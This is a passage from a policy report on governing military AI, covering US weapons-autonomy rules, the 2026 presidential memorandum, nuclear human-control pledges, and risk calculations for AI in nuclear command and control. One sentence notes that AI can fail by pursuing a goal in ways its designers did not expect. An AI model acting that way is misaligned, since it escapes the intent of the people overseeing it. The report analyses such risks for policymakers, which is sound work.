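The Pentagon's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR), part of a 2023 toolkit, is voluntary too. It lists social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors for project teams to consider. A team using it might notice that a targeting tool could damage an alliance, which the team would never learn from the American safety standard. But DAGR does not require any official to stop a project that does badly in the assessment.

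### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The strictest approval process in American policy applies to autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A weapon set to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, because choosing a model does not count as selecting a target.

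An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. These three officials check that the weapon stays within the area and time its commander intended, that testers have tried it against realistic enemy countermeasures, and that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use.

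The approval covers particular uses of the weapon. If the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. For example, a drone approved for attacking ships at sea would need a new review before it could attack trucks in a city.

Several types of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The classifier on the ship's display would probably be exempt too, but the general testing rules would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

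The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines weapons that can choose their own targets and explains how to get them approved.

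The directive also does not set a failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It assigns the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no thresholds itself.

Decision-support software can fall outside Directive 3000.09 because the directive covers only weapon systems. Suppose engineers build the launcher classifier into a missile battery, where it suggests targets to the crew. The battery is a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's testing rules apply. Now suppose the same classifier runs on a headquarters computer and produces a list of 80 targets, which an officer approves and sends to the battery. The battery is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected its targets, but the classifier is arguably not part of any weapon,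 so nobody has to test it under the directive.

Other rules, including the law of war and the manual on targeting, still apply, but they govern the officer's decision and don't specify how to test the software behind it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right. Classifying it this way would close the gap for targeting software, but the approach would be harder to apply to a language model that summarises reports for targeting officers one day and writes supply requests the next.

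The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear, because it depends partly on intention. A weapon that could choose its own targets can avoid the senior review if its owners intend to use it only on targets that people have selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the two categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy a weapon.

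### The case for speed

American policy changed direction in January 2026, when the Department of War published a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. It set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements set by departmental policy rather than by law. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

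The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on June 5. It rescinded NSM-25 and the associated guidance, including the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

NSPM-11 still requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. The memorandum also prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. But these requirements do not become stricter as the stakes rise, and some are loose. For example, "controllability" means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, so a headquarters could arguably comply by reviewing the system's strike recommendations the next morning.

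Grading by use may return in another form. NSPM-11 required officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which have their own high-impact category.

According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum reflects a growing view in the White House that national security agencies are moving too slowly on AI. In its case for speed, the White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept advanced technology from the armed forces while rivals deployed AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It argues that AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise, with less harm to civilians. It also wants to close the gap between the models available to the public and those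 available to national security staff.

Delaying a new model leaves the old one's mistakes in place. An analyst who has to wait a year for a better translation model will misread messages that the new one would have got right. For translation and routing, where people can correct most errors, delay may well do more harm than a few extra faults.

The argument is much weaker for strike recommendations, because a model's general improvement is poor evidence about how it behaves in a particular targeting tool. Suppose a command uses one language model in twelve tools and its testers need a week for each, so they cannot finish in 30 days. The command could move the new model into the translation tool at once and keep the old one in the targeting tool until testers have checked the new one there. A single deadline for every use discourages this and puts the most pressure on the longest tests.

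Critics worry about this kind of pressure. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new Directive 3000.09 sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of supporting constitutional rights only in words.

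Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons, and that Congress should write the central role of human judgement into law. Commanders have strong reasons to reject a missile that might hit their own troops, but they get much weaker feedback from a decision support tool, because a wrong recommendation may look like a success until someone investigates the strike.

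NSPM-11 also requires contracts to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the memorandum to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An army has good reason to want software that nobody can switch off during a battle, but the requirement also removes a possible safeguard, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can no longer withdraw its model on its own.

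### The overdue directive and the defence bills

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new edition, though it may have met the deadline without releasing the text. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so some members may know more than the public does. Until a new edition appears, the directive's 2023 edition is the best available guide to the policy.

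Congress has tried to influence the revision through the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision responds to concern about AI that generates target lists and operational plans. The directive would then cover the headquarters computer with the list of 80 targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change".

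NOTUS reported that the Senate committee's version would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The bill would give the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement the force of law without explaining what it involves.

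The reporting rule may matter more, because a record of every incident would let Congress see for the first time how often these systems fail in use. The provisions' outlook in the full Congress was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

An earlier law, the defence act for 2026, requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also creates a committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. A common assessment would help programme offices compare models, but each office would still have to test its chosen model in its own tools.

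### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Nuclear use is the one area where several governments have made similar commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. Britain and France joined it that year in a similar commitment to human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

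The American, British and French commitments cover "informing" a decision, which includes at least some of the work in early warning and intelligence, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. A country could honour that statement and still let software produce all the information on which its leader decides.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the 2024 framework that had made the American pledge a binding prohibition for agencies. The unclassified text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex that might. The pledge has some backing in law, because the defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. There is no public evidence that the United States intends to give the decision to a machine.

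None of these pledges comes with inspections. Another government cannot easily tell whether a person or a program assessed a warning, because the assessment happens inside a secret command centre. The pledges are useful as statements of intent, and a leader who broke one would face political consequences if the breach became known. Saltini and Pan point out that the pledges do not limit the probability of an accidental launch, because a person can approve a strike on the basis of a false warning.

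### Whether the armed forces follow the rules

Rules are good evidence of what a government wants its forces to do, but poor evidence of what happens in a headquarters. They state who must sign for a weapon, what evidence that person should see and which uses the government considers most dangerous. When a rule changes, as in June 2026, outsiders can see that the government's priorities have changed.

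The little evidence on compliance is not encouraging. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that two documents defining the responsibilities of the Pentagon's AI office were still drafts in June 2024, so people elsewhere in the department were unclear about what the office was supposed to do. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, addressed compliance more directly. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

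Whether a team followed the guidelines does not show whether its system is safe, because a team can complete every form for a classifier that fails in fog, or skip a form and still test its classifier well. An auditor needs records from actual use. For the classifier that flags launchers, the most useful record would be how often analysts reject a flag. If most flags are wrong and analysts reject almost none of them, the analysts are not providing the independent check that put the software in category 3.

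## Calculating the chance that a whole chain fails

A record of how often analysts reject false flags shows how well one safeguard works. A government also needs to know how often an error will get past every safeguard and end in a strike. It can calculate this with probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for nuclear power stations. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safeguards that should stop it, and multiply the probabilities of failure along the way. Saltini and Pan want governments to apply the method to NC3.

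### From reactor accidents to a numerical benchmark

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical reactor accidents and required several layers of protection against them. They did not calculate how likely an accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. But until the late 1960s its engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to show this, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

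The engineers borrowed a tool from NASA and the aircraft industry. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that the probability on each branch depends on what has already happened. A pump that almost never fails on a normal day may fail quite often after an earthquake.

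Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led a three-year project that used both fault trees and event trees. They published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Its summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the limited data justified. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to use such techniques with caution.

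Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The study had been better at finding weak points than at estimating how likely a meltdown was. Interest in the method revived, and by 1982 the NRC was using it in licensing reviews and to decide what to inspect.

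In 1986 the NRC proposed a benchmark that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean less than one large release in 10,000 years on average. Saltini and Pan present this benchmark as a model for nuclear command, but it had a weaker status than their account suggests. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners put it forward only for their staff to examine. The staff spent years trying to define a "large release" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the benchmark far stricter than the NRC's own public health goals.

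The NRC replaced the earlier benchmark with limits on two quantities that were easier to calculate. Serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents. Multiplied together, the two limits allow a release about once in 100,000 years, roughly ten times as often as the benchmark had allowed.

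### A ceiling for accidental launches

Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear states first agree on a broad goal, that AI in NC3 should not increase the risk of nuclear use. The states would then turn this goal into a number. Saltini and Pan give the example of keeping the probability of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

The ceiling would apply to the whole arrangement of AI, older software and people, so each country could choose its own design. Saltini and Pan favour probabilities partly because engineers cannot trace a fault through an opaque model but can still count how often the model fails, which is all a probability calculation needs.

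Saltini and Pan do not derive their ceiling of 1 in 10 million. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who has studied nuclear risk since the 1980s, argues that people have to settle what level of risk is acceptable before they can judge a proposed reform. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he points out that a change that would be reckless if the yearly risk of nuclear war were one in a million might be very desirable if the risk were one in a hundred. He also estimates that a full-scale nuclear war would probably kill more than a billion people. If every accidental launch led to such a war, Saltini and Pan's ceiling would permit an average of about 100 deaths a year. That is far fewer than die on the roads, but many people would reject treating the possible end of civilisation as equivalent to 100 deaths a year.

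If the ceiling applies to each of the nine nuclear-armed states separately, the combined limit is close to one in a million.

When physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly set a similar ceiling of roughly 3 in a million on the chance of global catastrophe he could accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Physicists ruled out the danger by studying the nuclear reactions involved, which gave much better evidence than the number did.

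### An event tree with invented figures

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree whose initiating event is an AI system hallucinating threat data. A redundant system may correct the data automatically. If it doesn't, an operator may check the report against the original data from the early-warning sensors. If both fail, the false report becomes the basis for strike recommendations.

They give no figures for the branches. The ones in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

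| Step | Invented figure | False reports that get this far | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a threat that does not exist | 2 a year | 2 a year | 6 months |
| Redundant system misses the error | 1 in 100 | 0.02 a year | 50 years |
| Operator misses the error | 1 in 10 | 0.002 a year | 500 years |
| Leaders act on the report | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000002 a year | 500,000 years |

The calculation is:

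accidental launches per year = 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000002

A rate of 2 in a million per year, or one accident in 500,000 years, is 20 times Saltini and Pan's ceiling. That rate also covers only one initiating event. To get the total, engineers would have to build a tree for every other way an accident could start, such as a faulty sensor or a training tape loaded by mistake, and add up the results.

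The next table shows how the result changes if a government changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Accidental launches per million years | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 times |
| Operator misses 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 times |
| AI makes a tenth as many false reports | 0.2 | 2 times |
| Redundant system misses 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 2 times |
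| A second redundant system, also missing 1 in 100 | 0.02 | one fifth |
| No operator check | 20 | 200 times |

The second redundant system lowers the risk most, by a factor of 100, and is the only change here that brings it under the ceiling. Even an AI that makes a tenth as many mistakes leaves the risk at twice the ceiling. Because the calculation multiplies the steps together, a tenfold improvement has the same effect at any step, so a government can make that improvement wherever it is cheapest. The hundredfold reduction assumes that the two systems fail independently, and much of it disappears if both can fail for the same reason.

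The yearly average can hide when the danger occurs. Suppose leaders would act on 1 in 10 false reports during a crisis but on only 1 in 100,000 at other times, and that crises take up 1 percent of the time. The average is still about 1 in 1,000, so the result for the year hardly changes. But during a crisis, accidental launches would occur at a rate of 200 in a million per year, which is 2,000 times the ceiling. A government that looked only at the average might spend its money on better checks in peacetime, when they do little good.

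A ceiling on accidental launches also does not limit missed attacks. A government could meet the ceiling by switching off its warning system, so it would need a second limit on how often the system may miss a real attack.

### Why nobody can prove that a system meets the ceiling

The most direct evidence would be a long record without accidents. Suppose the probability of an accident is p in each of n years, and the years are independent. The probability of getting through all of them safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5 percent:

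(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. After 100 years without an accidental launch, a rate of 3 percent a year is still plausible. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million a year, a country would need 30 million years without an accidental launch.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied this test to the United States and Russia. They counted 37 years, from 1975 to 2012, without either country launching because of a false alarm. That put the upper limit on the chance of such a launch at 8 percent a year. Including the years since then lowers the limit to about 6 percent, which is still 600,000 times the ceiling.

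An event tree helps because engineers can test some parts of the chain even though they can't test the whole. To show that the redundant system in the example misses no more than 1 false report in 100, testers need about 300 simulated false reports with no misses. For the operator, 30 exercises without an error would support an error rate of 1 in 10. But supporting the last figure, the one for national leaders, would take 3,000 occasions on which leaders believed they were under attack and did not launch. A war game can imitate such an occasion, but the players know that no missiles will fly, so the figure for leaders remains a guess.

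Near misses provide some more evidence. Hellman compares a year without nuclear war to a coin that lands on tails, and says it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the example of the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. That month a tyre burst on the runway, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had already been bursting at least ten times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than one burst in ten had punctured a tank. Analysts could have estimated the chances of the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft. For nuclear command, they have records of false alarms, which cover the early steps of the chain, but hardly any evidence about the last step.

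The calculation also treats any initiating event that nobody thought of as having zero probability, which makes the total too low. Reactor engineers still have this problem, even though they have much more operating experience than nuclear commanders do. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies have almost universally found that the method dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents. One reason may be that analysts have usually modelled one reactor at a time, as *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) notes. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors on the same site.

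An enemy makes the chance of failure harder to calculate, because the failures an attacker causes are not random. A hacker who finds a way to insert false missile tracks will wait for a crisis and try to fool the AI and the redundant system at the same time. Multiplying the two systems' average failure rates would badly underestimate the chance that the attack succeeds. The NRC's advisers warned in 1980 that sabotage and earthquakes made very low accident rates difficult to demonstrate even for reactors.

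Finally, an AI model may change too quickly for past tests to be a reliable guide to how often it will fail. Valves of the same design fail at much the same rate from year to year, but an update can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers do not expect. The 300 successful tests would then apply to a model that is no longer in use. The Pentagon aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of release, which would make this a constant problem for any system that depended on them.

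### What earlier models estimated

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model of a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm, using a fault tree based on the American warning procedure. When a sensor gives a first alert, operators investigate it in a missile display conference. If a second type of sensor confirms the alert, officers call a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a missile attack conference and brief the President.

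NORAD reported that from 1977 to 1983, false indications caused between 43 and 255 display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's system works similarly and that the rates had not changed much since. They added estimates for the frequency of crises, the time available to decide and the chance that leaders would launch. They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing different values from the plausible range of each input.

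| Assumption | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods as well as crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The highest figure in the first range is 350 times the lowest, and in the second range it is 5,000 times the lowest. Even the lowest figure overall, 0.001 percent a year, is 100 times Saltini and Pan's ceiling.

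These results are probably too high, mostly because of the estimate for leaders. No American or Russian leader has ever launched because of a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered it, after Russian sensors detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For events that have never happened, they first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the historical record. With only one case, that method gives an average launch probability of one in three. In the invented event tree, replacing 1 in 1,000 with one in three would raise the risk to about one launch in 1,500 years. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is the weakest part of their approach. They also warn that the model leaves out many possible failures, and including them would raise the estimated risk.

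The model is more useful for comparing reforms. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both lowered their alert level half the time, and neither could tell when the other had done so, the risk would roughly halve. These comparisons are less sensitive to the guess about leaders, because the figures before and after each reform use the same guess.

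Other estimates are just as uncertain. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) also used NORAD's data in *Accidental Nuclear War* and concluded that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so their figure cannot be turned into a yearly risk.

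Hellman puts the yearly risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. He rules out figures ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving the past 60 years would have been less than 1 in 500, which seems too low. At 0.1 percent, the world could expect to go on as it does now for about 1,000 years and through about 15 crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in war. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) used Bayes' theorem and found an expected probability above 50 percent for the previous 66 years. Spread evenly, 50 percent over that period is also about 1 percent a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men interpreted the same short history.

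*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war but does not quantify the total risk. The National Academies consider it more manageable to ask narrower questions, such as whether the communications in a command system work as intended. For an AI that routes messages, a government could answer that question by sending many test messages and counting the failures.

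### Adapting the method to AI

Two groups of researchers adapted the method to general-purpose AI in 2025. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the usual method cannot be applied to AI without changes. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the figures. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates. It can also fail in new ways, for instance by pursuing a goal in a way its designers did not expect.

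Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but they may not be enough to determine whether a system meets a ceiling. If each of the four figures in the invented event tree could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from a quarter of the ceiling to about 1,600 times it.

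*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI developers for treating tests of a model's abilities as measurements of risk. A test score is one input to a risk calculation. It has to be connected to a scenario that runs from the model's behaviour to the harm, with an estimate of how the steps depend on one another. For example, a vision model's error rate on satellite pictures helps estimate the risk of an accidental launch only when combined with how the operators and other sensors would respond.

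Touzet and colleagues also compared five fields: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combined probabilities with what they call deterministic guarantees, requirements that certain events must not happen in specified conditions, however unlikely those events are. Such guarantees are hard to give for opaque AI models, so they want more research on AI that engineers can prove to be safe. Until that exists, the strongest guarantees in a warning centre have to come from the equipment around the model, such as a launch system with no electronic connection to the model.

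### Numerical targets or fixed rules

The event tree quantifies Saltini and Pan's objection that a rule requiring human approval does not limit the risk. An operator who passes on nine out of ten false reports complies with the rule as fully as one who passes on one in ten, but the risk of an accidental launch is nine times as high. Experiments are needed to measure how often real operators make such mistakes. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to build on their commitment to human control by also agreeing on numerical targets.

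Targets have a weakness too, because a government eager to use AI would be choosing the figures in the calculation. In the example, changing the guess about leaders from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would bring the risk well below the ceiling without any change to the system. The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use the Reactor Safety Study to reassure the public, and the study's summary was misleadingly confident. A military that had already bought an AI warning system would be under similar pressure, and few outsiders could see its data.

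A country would struggle to check whether a rival follows detailed rules about its AI, and would have at least as much trouble checking a calculated probability of failure. It would need to know the error rates of the rival's sensors, software and officers, which a nuclear power is very unlikely to disclose.

The history of reactor regulation also supports numerical targets less than Saltini and Pan's proposal requires. The NRC kept some fixed requirements, as Saltini and Pan acknowledge, and it decided in 1990 that the results of risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* explains that the NRC's 1995 policy encouraged wider use of probabilities to complement the older approach, and plants still had to follow the existing rules.

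Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to calculate the risk for nuclear command, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because either outcome would show that promises of human control are not enough.

This is partly right. A government that doesn't know how often its officers catch a false warning doesn't know how much protection its promise provides. But the rule may still be useful even if nobody can calculate the total risk. In the event tree, removing the operator makes an accidental launch ten times more likely, whatever the other three figures are. Testers can measure that difference even if they never learn how leaders would behave.

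In 1987, the NRC's advisers suggested combining the two approaches by using the agency's safety goals to judge whether its regulations were adequate, rather than to judge individual plants. Under the same approach to nuclear command, human approval would remain compulsory, and the calculations would help decide what else the rule should require. If exercises showed that operators missed one false report in ten when they had two minutes and one in fifty when they had six, a government could change the rule to require at least six minutes.

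## When redundancy works and when it fails

In the hypothetical event tree, a fully independent backup system cut the risk of an accidental launch by a factor of 100. Real backups rarely achieve this, because the same problem often breaks both systems.

### Four forms of redundancy

Suppose a warning centre uses an AI model to look for missile launches in infrared satellite images. It could add four kinds of back-up.

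| Form | Example | Failures it can catch | Failures it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate equipment | A second server running the same model | Worn-out parts, or a power cut if each server has its own supply | Faults in the model, which both copies share |
| Different sensors or methods | A radar that looks for the same missiles | Errors peculiar to one sensor, such as a glint of sunlight | Errors in software that processes the data from both |
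| Non-AI fallback | Older rule-based software, or staff with maps and telephones | A model that crashes or that commanders switch off | Errors that nobody notices, because nobody knows to switch |
| Human check | An officer who compares each alert with the raw sensor data | Alerts that conflict with other evidence | Launches that the model never reported |

Duplicate equipment protects well against wear because two hard disks seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't automatically hold for mistakes in software design. A second copy of a program has the same flaws as the first and fails on the same inputs. Language models are a partial exception because their answers to the same input can vary. Running one twice may catch a random error, but probably not one that the model learned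 in training.

### How shared causes limit redundancy

If two channels each fail 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Engineers adjust this figure for common-cause failures, in which supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. The simplest adjustment is the beta-factor method. If p is the probability that one channel fails, and β (beta) is the share of its failures that have a shared cause, then:

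probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, which disable both channels at once. The second covers separate failures that coincide. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 10 in 10,000. The second is 0.009², or slightly less than 1 in 10,000. The pair's total probability of failure is therefore about 11 in 10,000, about 11 times the result of the simple calculation.

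| Arrangement | Failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|
| One channel | 100 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 1 |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | 11 |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared | 10 |
| Two channels, a hundredth of failures shared | 2 |

A third redundant channel adds almost nothing. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, Jones (2025) explains that no amount of redundancy can bring the failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures, which he says are typically a tenth of all failures. Removing shared causes is usually better, and he suggests using different technologies and manufacturers, shielding systems from each other, and avoiding shared power, controls or locations.

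Leaving out the first term, which covers shared causes, can make an estimate badly wrong even for ordinary equipment. In an example from ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a pair of computer disks has a 0.16 percent chance of failing within a year, but the calculated chance would be 0.03 percent if shared causes were ignored. In the event tree, adding a second redundant system that shared a tenth of its failures with the first would leave the risk at about twice Saltini and Pan's ceiling. If the two systems failed independently, the risk would be a fifth of the ceiling.

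β is hard to estimate. Two AI models that read the same satellite image could easily share much more than a tenth of their failures, and a short test won't reveal it. To show that two channels fail together no more than 1 time in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Life-critical software often has to be far more reliable than that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at the levels such software requires, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

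### Choosing a voting rule

Two channels can also disagree, so someone has to decide in advance what happens when they do. Suppose two independent detectors each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without a missile, and each miss 5 percent of missiles. The table shows how the rule for combining their outputs changes these error rates.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 5% |
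| Both must report a missile | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either report is enough | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two out of three must report one | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Suppose two detectors err independently, and each raises a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without a missile and misses 5 percent of missiles. If both must agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 percent (0.01 × 0.01), but the miss rate rises to 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²) because a missile gets through if either detector misses it. If either report is enough, the system raises 199 times as many false alarms but misses about a fortieth as many missiles. Adding a third detector and requiring two of the three to agree makes both kinds of error less common than with a single detector, although shared causes limit the improvement. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms had a shared cause, two detectors that had to agree would raise a false alarm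 in 0.11 percent of cases without a missile, instead of 0.01 percent.

Early warning can use different rules at different stages. A report from either sensor should be enough to make officers check their screens, since a false alarm at that stage wastes only a few minutes. A false alarm is much more dangerous if it reaches the President, so it makes sense to require both sensors to agree before the officers report an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) lists a similar rule among possible safeguards, that no nuclear launch decision should rest on a single source of information.

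For approving a strike, the stricter rule, which requires both sources to agree, is usually the right one to start with. If the image classifier and the radar analyst disagree about whether a vehicle is a launcher, the commander can hold fire and keep tracking it. This rule misses more real launchers, so some will escape. If a suspected launcher is about to fire on friendly troops, the harm from a miss may be great enough to justify acting on one good source.

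Civilian engineers can often make disagreement between redundant programs harmless. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew landed using back-up procedures. On the railway around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turned red if two control programs disagreed. A commander considering a strike has a similar fallback, which is not to fire. Nuclear warning has no such fallback, because officers who treat a disagreement as a false alarm may miss an attack, and officers who treat it as an attack may start a war.

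An enemy can hide a launch by blinding one sensor if both must agree, or cause a false alarm by fooling one sensor if a single report is enough. A two-out-of-three vote can withstand the loss of any one channel, provided the enemy can't attack the other two in the same way.

### Programs that different people wrote

One way to avoid shared software faults is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote. This method, called N-version programming, dates from 1978. Its supporters assumed that programs from separate teams would fail independently.

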